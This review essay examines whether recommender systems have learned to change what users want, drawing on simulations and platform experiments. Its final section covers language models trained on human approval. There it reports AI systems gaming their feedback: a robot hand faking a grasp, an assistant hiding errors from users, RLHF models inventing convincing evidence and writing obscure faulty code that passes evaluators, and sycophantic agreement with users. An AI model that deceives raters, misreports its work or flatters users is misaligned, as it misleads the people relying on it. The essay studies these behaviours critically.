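Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate how a recommender changes its users' tastes and to penalize it for doing so. They represent both tastes and items as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites.

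The simulated users start with tastes around 130°. They gradually adopt tastes that they expect to be easy to satisfy, judging by what their feed contains. A recommender can therefore shift their tastes by filling their feeds with one kind of item. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule for how tastes change from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences.

The setup also gave the recommender an incentive to change users' tastes. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80° or 270°, and least randomly near 270°. A recommender can serve users better when their choices are consistent, so it gets the most engagement from users at 270°.

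Two recommenders were trained with the same algorithm and the same reward, which was how much the user valued the chosen items, given their tastes at the time. The long-horizon recommender had a discount factor γ of 0.99, while the myopic one had a γ of 0 and so counted only immediate reward. The long-horizon recommender drove nearly everyone's tastes to one region of the circle. The myopic one moved them in the same direction, but much less. When items were chosen at random, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted toward the other region.

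This comparison is better controlled than the one in the news simulation, since only the discount factor changed. The myopic recommender got no reward from later changes in taste, so the drift it caused was a by-product. The long-horizon recommender caused much more drift because it was rewarded for future engagement.

Engagement alone doesn't show whether a recommender has changed its users' tastes, because it counts a user as satisfied either way. Carroll and colleagues therefore also judged each chosen item against the user's initial tastes and against the tastes the same user would have had with random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. They regard both as "safe", in the sense that a departure from either is a reason to investigate, though not necessarily harmful.

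They then trained new recommenders on the sum of all three measures, with equal weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t \cdot u_t \;+\; x_t \cdot u_0 \;+\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\,\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item chosen at step $t$, $u_t$ is the user's current taste, $u_0$ is the initial taste and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ is the taste under random recommendations. The two extra terms fall when the system leads users toward items they would not otherwise have liked, so they act as a penalty.

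| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but the items its users ended up choosing were worth nothing when judged by their initial tastes. With the penalty, the items users chose were worth 6.21 by the same measure, and their tastes stayed closer to both baselines.

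The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, leaving the system with less engagement than the ordinary myopic one, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The gains in the last two columns are expected, because the penalized systems were trained to raise those numbers. The results show that the penalty can restrain a long-horizon recommender, but whether users are better off depends on whether the baselines are good.

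A random feed only approximates having no recommender, because it reflects whatever content happens to be available, and Jiang and colleagues' random recommender also changed users' tastes. Initial tastes are a poor baseline for anyone who wants their tastes to develop. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a rule that lets a system shift a person's preferences away from a baseline, but only by a limited amount and at a limited speed. The right baseline depends on cultural and developmental context, so no single baseline will suit every user.

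### Forecasting tastes from clicks

The results in the table relied on knowing exactly how the simulated users change. A real company would have only records of what it showed people and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 such records from their simulated users, with ten choices in each record. At every step, the network estimates the user's current tastes, and a fixed formula converts that estimate into a predicted choice. Training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong.

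The software forecasts how a new recommender would change users' tastes before any real user tries it. The recommender offers some items, the network predicts the user's choice, and the software adds that choice to the history and repeats the process.

The network's estimates of users' tastes were nearly as accurate as exact calculations by a program given the rules, but its scores for manipulative recommenders were less reliable. Carroll and colleagues trained long-horizon recommenders on the network's simulated choices, then compared the network's scores for them with the true scores. Each score below is the sum of the three measures of value.

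| Long-horizon recommender | Score according to the network | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| With penalty | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The network ranked the two recommenders correctly but gave the manipulative one more than twice its true score. One likely reason is that the manipulative recommender led users into situations that were rare in the network's training data. A company could use such forecasts to compare recommenders, but it could badly underestimate the harm the worst one would do.

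The method also needs the right formula for how users' tastes lead to their choices. In these tests, moderate errors in the formula did little damage, and larger ones did more. A company could partly check the formula by testing how well it predicts real clicks, but different tastes can produce the same clicks.

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, also account for users' changing interests, but they penalize the consumption of harmful content instead of departures from a baseline. In a simulation of film recommendations that started from real data, their recommenders combined a high click rate with low harm better than the alternatives did. This approach requires someone to decide which content is harmful, though not which changes in taste are natural.

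### What simulated users can and cannot show

Experiments with simulated users give fairly strong evidence of what a learning algorithm does when changing users would increase its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans's program and Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon recommender both learned to change users without being programmed to. The simulations also show that myopic learning removes one reason to change tastes but does not prevent them from changing.

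These studies cannot show that real people change in the ways the researchers assumed, or how quickly. In each study, the researchers made sure that the recommender could increase its reward by changing users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on this incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this. The amount of drift in these studies is therefore not an estimate of the amount on any actual website.

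The simulated users are also unusually passive. Carroll and colleagues' users must choose something from every menu, and Kasirzadeh and Evans's users stay for all 30 posts. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modelled people who know that content influences them and cut back on it. These users could prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions and still get some benefit from the platform. This result also depends on the strong assumption that people notice the influence while it is happening.

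### Users simulated by language models

Some recent studies simulate users with language models instead of equations, so researchers don't have to write a formula for how tastes change. The model receives a description of a person and a record of what that person has seen, then selects what to click.

*SimUSER* (2025) showed 50 users simulated by a language model only action and horror films, and had them rate 500 random films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. The users came to rate the genres they had seen more highly, particularly after 20 pages, and tended to rate very different genres lower. This resembles the exposure effect, in which people come to prefer what they encounter often. But the language model was trained on a great deal of text about how tastes develop, so it may be imitating a plausible film fan instead of responding as a person would.

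The largest of these simulations, in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), focused more on what users saw than on what they wanted. It included 5,000 simulated buyers of office products and 20,000 of toys, starting from real Amazon purchase histories. In each of 15 cycles, every simulated buyer picked one item from a list, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on the new choices.

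They compared two conventional recommenders, which score each item, with two generative ones, which produce a code for an item piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. The conventional systems generally narrowed each buyer's recommendations more, and they made different buyers' recommendations alike more quickly. Larger generative models kept more variety. Since the systems learned only to predict choices, this narrowing looks like a by-product, similar to the drift under Jiang and colleagues' Oracle. The amount of such drift also seems to depend on the recommender's design as well as its reward.

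Small changes in instructions can alter how these simulated users behave. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) took simulated users who browsed little and told the language model to make them very active, without changing their tastes. The users then kept accepting items deep into the list, where the recommendations suited them less and less. In a study of drift, this could look like a broadening of taste. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) reviews similar work on opinions. In one study, networks of language models drifted toward consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias. In another, thousands of language models formed networks that became polarized.

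It is also hard to find out why a simulated user's choices change. Ma and Ren (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, describe most of these simulators as opaque and propose keeping records that let researchers check each choice against the intended profile. With an equation for changing tastes, researchers can read the assumptions directly, even though the equation may be wrong.

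Researchers are making simulated users more realistic. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), language models matched human preferences better when they also received details of a person's daily life. The tests checked whether the models could recover people's past preferences, predict their ratings and reproduce their actions while shopping online. A simulated user could pass these tests and still react differently to months of recommendations than the person it imitates. Researchers would need to follow real people as their feeds change to find out whether this happens.

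## Have deployed recommender systems changed what people want?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that recommender systems have changed what people want, and that they learned to do so. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that social media algorithms typically maximize clicks, and that making users more predictable can get more clicks than showing them what they already like. People with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict, so an algorithm that learns to change its users' minds will push them toward extremes. Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

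A recommender system has gamed its feedback by changing what people want only if people's preferences changed, the change raised the system's score, and training or testing favoured the system because it caused the change.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Russell's passage and asks for evidence. According to the post, a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, but current ones probably don't. Making people more predictable is hard, and any gain from it would probably be too small to distinguish from noise. A system can gain much more by finding what people already want to click on. The post also distinguishes tastes from information. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel may watch its next ten videos because they now know it exists, not because their tastes have changed.

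### Which recommenders look ahead?

Another objection is that many recommenders do not plan. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes how Twitter ranked posts in April 2023. Its algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or spend two minutes on it. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Training a system to predict these reactions does not reward it for making someone click more next month.

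Some companies have used reinforcement learning, which can give such credit. The best-known case is YouTube, where Chen, Beutel and colleagues built a recommender with the REINFORCE algorithm and described it in 2019. They had to train it on records skewed by what an earlier recommender had chosen to show people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this problem with a simulation of ten items, with values from 1 to 10, in which the old recommender showed the worst items most often. Without a correction for the skew, the new recommender learns to favour the middle items and shows the best one less than 5% of the time. Adding the correction lets it find the best item.

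The correction gives more weight to choices that the new recommender would make more often than the old one did. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies it to a series of recommendations by multiplying the ratios:

$$\omega = \prod_{\tau=t_1}^{t_2} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_\tau \mid x_\tau)}{\pi_b(a_\tau \mid x_\tau)}$$

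Here $\pi_\theta$ is the new policy, $\pi_b$ is the old one, and $a_\tau$ is the item recommended in situation $x_\tau$. Training makes each recommendation more or less likely according to the discounted reward that followed it. If a video leads someone to click on five more, training credits the video with those clicks, whether it changed the person's tastes or only introduced them to a series.

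This method handles slow changes poorly. A return that covers one session omits any clicks that come weeks later because the user's tastes changed. Longer sequences also make the weights unstable. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to make each of 50 choices, the sequence gets a weight of about 117, so a few unusual records can dominate the result. A recommender trained this way could learn to exploit a passing mood more easily than to radicalize someone over a year.

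Facebook has at least experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications, according to a reply to the forum post. This made the commenter more worried, because the method involves some planning. The commenter could not tell from Facebook's paper whether a myopic method would have worked as well.

Companies can also select for long-run effects without building a recommender that plans. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use live tests to find ranking algorithms that keep users coming back. YouTube's engineers tested successive versions of their REINFORCE recommender on real users, and each version became the standard for testing the next. Such tests are outer loops like those in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, so they could favour a version that changed its users even if that version only predicted clicks. Russell's claim could therefore hold without algorithms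 that plan, provided the tests last long enough for users to change.

Outsiders can rarely check what a company selected for. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* describes companies' public documentation of their algorithms as minimal, and it draws partly on documents leaked by the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen.

### Switching the algorithm off

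Records of what people watch cannot settle whether recommendations changed them. Tech Policy Press' *From filter bubbles, echo chambers, and rabbit holes to feedback loops* points out that such data mix the user's contribution with the algorithm's. For example, many people suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers to extreme videos, but later studies found that viewers often reached them through links from other sites or through their own subscriptions. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of one such study, as saying that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do.

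Randomized experiments avoid this problem. Researchers ran several with Meta during the 2020 US election. One, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feeds to ones that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But their political attitudes did not detectably change, and neither did their hostility toward the other party, which the researchers measured between two weeks and three months after the start.

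The experiment in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* left the algorithm on but cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess, who worked on the experiments, describes a similar result when the team reduced the number of reshared posts.

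These results count against the idea that Facebook's feed was continually sustaining people's opinions. They are weaker evidence about whether it had changed those opinions earlier. Most participants had presumably used the feed for years. If it had already changed their views, and those changes lasted without it, a few months with a different feed would not reveal them.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four controlled experiments on YouTube recommendations, with nearly 9,000 participants on a custom-built video site. The researchers added the suspected cause of polarization by altering the recommendations to create filter bubbles, in which people see only one side, and "rabbit holes" that lead to more extreme videos. The recommendations had little effect on people's political views. But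 participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The study is therefore good evidence that recommendations don't change political views quickly, but it provides little evidence about the effects of months of viewing.

### Posts that people engage with but don't want

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order without being told which list each post came from.

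The table gives the differences between the two lists in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. A difference of 0.2 SD would move an average answer from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

| Outcome | Algorithm's posts compared with the newest posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
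| Wanting to see such posts, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such posts, political only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Yet people wanted the political posts it selected less. The algorithm apparently drew on reactions users already had, such as anger, without making them want the posts that provoked those reactions.

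This fits poorly with Russell's account, because a system that had changed people's tastes should be showing them things they now want. But these users were on Twitter before the study, and nobody knows what they would have wanted if they had never used Twitter. Milli and colleagues surveyed them at one point in time, so the study can't show whether reading the posts changed their feelings for more than a few minutes.

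X, formerly Twitter, has since provided an example of a score favouring unwanted content. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) by saying that the algorithm's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger. People replied angrily, so the algorithm showed them more. X then increased the weight on predicted replies fifteenfold for posts by friends, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If that is right, the problem came from what the score counted, and X could greatly reduce it without first changing people's tastes back.

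### A week of more or less hostility

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that changing a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working with the other party. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

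Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. Over the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts down in some participants' feeds and added hostile posts to others', while control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated their warmth toward supporters of the other party from 0 to 100.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
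| Change in exposure, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth after the experiment | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American party hostility. The confidence intervals nearly reach zero, but the two experiments support each other because their effects have opposite signs. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but had faded by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect on party hostility lasted.

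The experiment, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), shows that the order of posts can change attitudes. It doesn't show that X's own algorithm learned to change them, because the researchers chose the order. They found no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent, although likes and reposts were slightly more common with more hostility and slightly less common with less. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a small drop in time spent among people whose feeds had less hostility. Such a drop would give a company a reason to keep hostile posts, but it could happen simply because people find those posts hard to ignore.

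### Switching the algorithm on

The strongest evidence that a deployed recommender changed its users comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could study what happened when people turned the algorithm on, which the Meta experiments had not done.

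| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Expressed negative views of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

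The effects are in percentage points. All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant and none in the last column are, even though that half of the experiment had three times as many participants. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them more posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those activists, whose posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who spent the seven weeks with the algorithm ended up with chronological feeds containing 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Turning the algorithm off therefore leaves part of its influence in place, which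 would also explain why the Meta experiments found no change in attitudes.

Another possible explanation is that people on the chronological feed, who had deliberately changed X's default setting, differ from other users in ways that make them react differently. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits and got similar results, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

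The changes also differ from the ones Russell predicted. The algorithm moved opinions in one political direction, but it did not measurably affect partisanship or hostility between the parties. The researchers did not measure whether people became easier to predict. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the effects seem to come from increased engagement and the amplification of content, not from direct ideological persuasion. That is consistent with the shift in opinion being a by-product of promoting engaging posts. The posts X's algorithm promoted averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed, and many of the political ones were conservative. The preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, could also have contributed, but an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing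 content in 2016, long before he bought the company.

### More engaging posts or changed users?

When people switched on X's algorithm, their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations and their opinions changed. The algorithm also showed them more engaging posts, which would have raised engagement even if their opinions had stayed the same, so we can't conclude that the change in opinion raised engagement.

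Let $E(f,u)$ be the engagement of a person in state $u$ with feed $f$. If the experiment replaces the old feed $f_0$ with the new feed $f_1$ and the person changes from $u_0$ to $u_1$, the total effect is

$$E(f_1,u_1)-E(f_0,u_0) = \underbrace{E(f_1,u_0)-E(f_0,u_0)}_{\text{more engaging posts}} + \underbrace{E(f_1,u_1)-E(f_1,u_0)}_{\text{changed person}}$$

Russell's claim requires the last term to be positive. None of these experiments measured it separately.

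| Experiment | Did preferences or attitudes move? | Did the move raise engagement? | Was the system selected for causing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram | No detectable change | No move to test | Not tested |
| Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | No measurable change | No move to test | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, altered video recommendations | Little change | Not shown | Not tested, since researchers altered the recommendations |
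| Milli and colleagues, Twitter's ranking | Momentary feelings only | Not shown | Not tested |
| Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts on X | Yes, for attitudes | Not shown | Not tested, since researchers chose the ranking |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X's own algorithm | Yes, for attitudes and accounts followed | Not shown | Not tested |

Even the entries marked "yes" are not clear evidence that people's tastes changed. Opinions about Ukraine and warmth toward political opponents are different from a taste for certain posts. Following an account is closer to such a taste, but it could also reflect new information, as with the viewer who discovers a YouTube channel. The evidence so far supports the claim that a deployed recommender influenced people, but it doesn't establish whether any recommender learned to do so. The null results don't refute Russell's claim either, because most of the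 experiments were short or began after people had used the system for years.

### What platforms would need to measure

A platform could measure the missing term by giving people different recommenders for several months and then the same feed for a week. Any difference in engagement during that week would come from changes in the people, including which accounts they knew about. The platform could separate tastes from knowledge by filling the shared feed with posts from accounts new to everyone. New users would be the best participants, since the platform's algorithm would not yet have influenced them.

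Russell's prediction that recommenders make people more predictable needs a similar test. A recommender's accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting clicks or because it chooses items whose clicks are easier to predict, so the platform would have to use one frozen prediction model and the same set of posts throughout. If the model became better at predicting the clicks of one recommender's users than those of another's, the first recommender would have made its users more predictable.

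To show selection, researchers would need company records of what each version's training rewarded, how far ahead it counted rewards, which versions the company tested, and why it launched the ones it did. They could test the claim most directly by training two versions that differ only in the weight on later engagement, as Carroll and colleagues did with simulated users, and comparing how much each changes real people. If the version with more weight on later engagement changed people more, and that change raised their engagement, all three parts of the claim would have support. The experiment would deliberately expose people to a system that might learn to manipulate them, so participants would have to agree to that risk beforehand.

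Comparisons between individual users would still miss one kind of influence. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm rewards people for writing certain kinds of posts, and those posts reach everyone, including people with chronological feeds. If X's algorithm led people to write angrier posts, both groups in an experiment would read them, and the difference between the groups would understate the algorithm's effect. To measure this influence, a platform would have to assign different algorithms to whole communities that seldom read each other's posts.

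## Why do language models trained on approval flatter and mislead?

Researchers can trace the effects of feedback more closely in language models than in recommender systems, because some developers publish the comparisons they trained on and the model versions they saved at each stage. With these records, researchers can check what raters prefer, whether a reward model learns that preference, and how the language model's behaviour then changes.

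The problem predates chatbots. In 2017, a team that trained agents on people's comparisons of video clips tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to have grasped it. The evaluators wanted a real grasp, but they approved because the camera angle hid the failure.

### Raters who see only part of the work

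*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does when raters can't see everything. Its example is an assistant that installs software by typing commands. If an installation fails, the assistant can send the error message somewhere the user never looks. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failure.

Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and let $O(s)$ be what the user sees of it. The user forms a belief $B$ about what happened and scores the sequence by its expected value under that belief:

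$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\; G(s')$$

With enough comparisons, RLHF finds the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, which may differ from the one with the highest average $G$.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. A failure is worth −5 if the user sees the error and −6 if the assistant hides it, because the user then has to hunt for the fault. Half of the attempted installations succeed. When the screen stays blank, the user thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so they value the result at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

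| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value in the user's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −1.2 |
| Tries, and shows any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 2.0 | 4.4 |

Training on this user's comparisons favours a policy that hides errors, even though the user would be better off seeing them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy appears to achieve more than it does.

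They also describe overjustification, in which the assistant gives up some of the work's value to make good work look good. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the user. If it leaves no message, the user is only half convinced that anything happened and values it at 5. A long log might waste a little of the user's time and lower the true value to 9, but remove all doubt. Training then favours the log, because the user values that result at 9 instead of 5.

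Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF produces a policy worse than the best one available, that policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided the same events always look the same to the rater. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in real products.

Hiding errors works only while users don't expect it. A user who knew that this assistant hides every error would read a blank screen as a failure and value it at −6. More generally, a rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average, but few users know a chatbot's habits that well.

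### Raters who have little time

Raters can also miss errors in plain view if checking takes too long. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training exploits this. In one task, a language model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

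The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and none knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

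For the story questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model using one of two reward models. The general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two chatbots, and the task-specific one from people's judgments of arguments about such stories. For the programming tasks, they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

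| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The paper's abstract lists increases of 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programs in the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong outputs than before.

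Before RLHF, the model already invented evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After RLHF, the model invented more convincing evidence, such as plausible statistics, and stopped contradicting itself in its arguments. Its faulty programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. Some faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3%, but evaluators more easily recognized it as faulty.

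In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model had little chance of learning to answer the story questions correctly. The software cut each story off after about 480 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story, so they could reward a persuasive argument but not check it against the text. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

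The researchers then gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full text. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

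The original result is still good evidence that a model trained on a score that can't detect errors may become better at misleading people. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers, and those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. But the experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which a model can often earn approval by being right.

### Raters who like agreement

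A rater who sees the whole answer and has time to check it may still prefer an answer that agrees with them. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) measured this kind of sycophancy. In the test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks a question about politics, philosophy or research on language technology and offers two positions to choose from. The quality of the arguments doesn't depend on who is asking, but models tended to choose the position that matched the user's beliefs.

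In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured four forms of sycophancy in more natural conversations with five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

| Form | What the user does | What the assistants did |
|---|---|---|
| Biased feedback | Says they like or wrote a poem, argument or solution, or that they dislike it or didn't write it | Made their comments more positive or more negative to match |
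| Giving way | Replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Often apologized for correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions |
| Biased answers | Suggests a wrong answer but says they are really not sure | Became less accurate, by up to 27% for Llama 2 |
| Mimicry | Credits a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the error, though they could name the right poet when asked |

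All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined what such feedback rewards. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from comparisons that Anthropic had published and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the rater's choice from the labels:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

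Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is how much the feature matters. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters did.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice, though not always the best. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning a comparison by more than about six percentage points, so raters were not choosing on flattery alone.

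Sharma and colleagues also tested human raters and Claude 2's reward model on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a convincing sycophantic response above a blunt correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. People also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

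These people did not hold the misconceptions themselves and had no access to the internet, so some of them were probably fooled. The sycophantic responses were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had told a model to agree with the user and then picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The test shows that raters can't always tell a convincing argument for a falsehood from the truth, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

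### Mixed effects of optimization

If a reward model favours sycophancy, choosing or training for high scores should produce more of it. Sharma and colleagues tested this in two ways and got mixed results. They had a language model write up to 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses reduced biased answers and mimicry. They also tested Claude 2 at different points in its reinforcement learning and found that biased feedback and mimicry increased during training.

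Mimicry fell with one method and rose with the other, even though both used the same reward model. The methods started from different language models and used different prompts, either of which might explain the difference.

As a control, the researchers gave the reward model the same conversations with a request for truthful responses added at the beginning. Selecting responses by these scores produced less sycophancy than selecting by the ordinary ones. Without the request, then, the reward model sometimes scored agreeable responses above truthful ones, even where using it made the assistant less sycophantic than before.

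Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages of training had probably contributed.

### Was the flattery there before RLHF?

Base models learn only to predict text, without anyone rating their answers, so if they are sycophantic too, raters can't be the whole cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results, which conflicted. Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency. But when the blogger nostalgebraist ran part of the same test on OpenAI's base models in 2023, the models showed little or no sycophancy.

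Yao and colleagues argue that researchers were measuring two behaviours and overlooking how firmly each model held its answers. They define a model's lead as

$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

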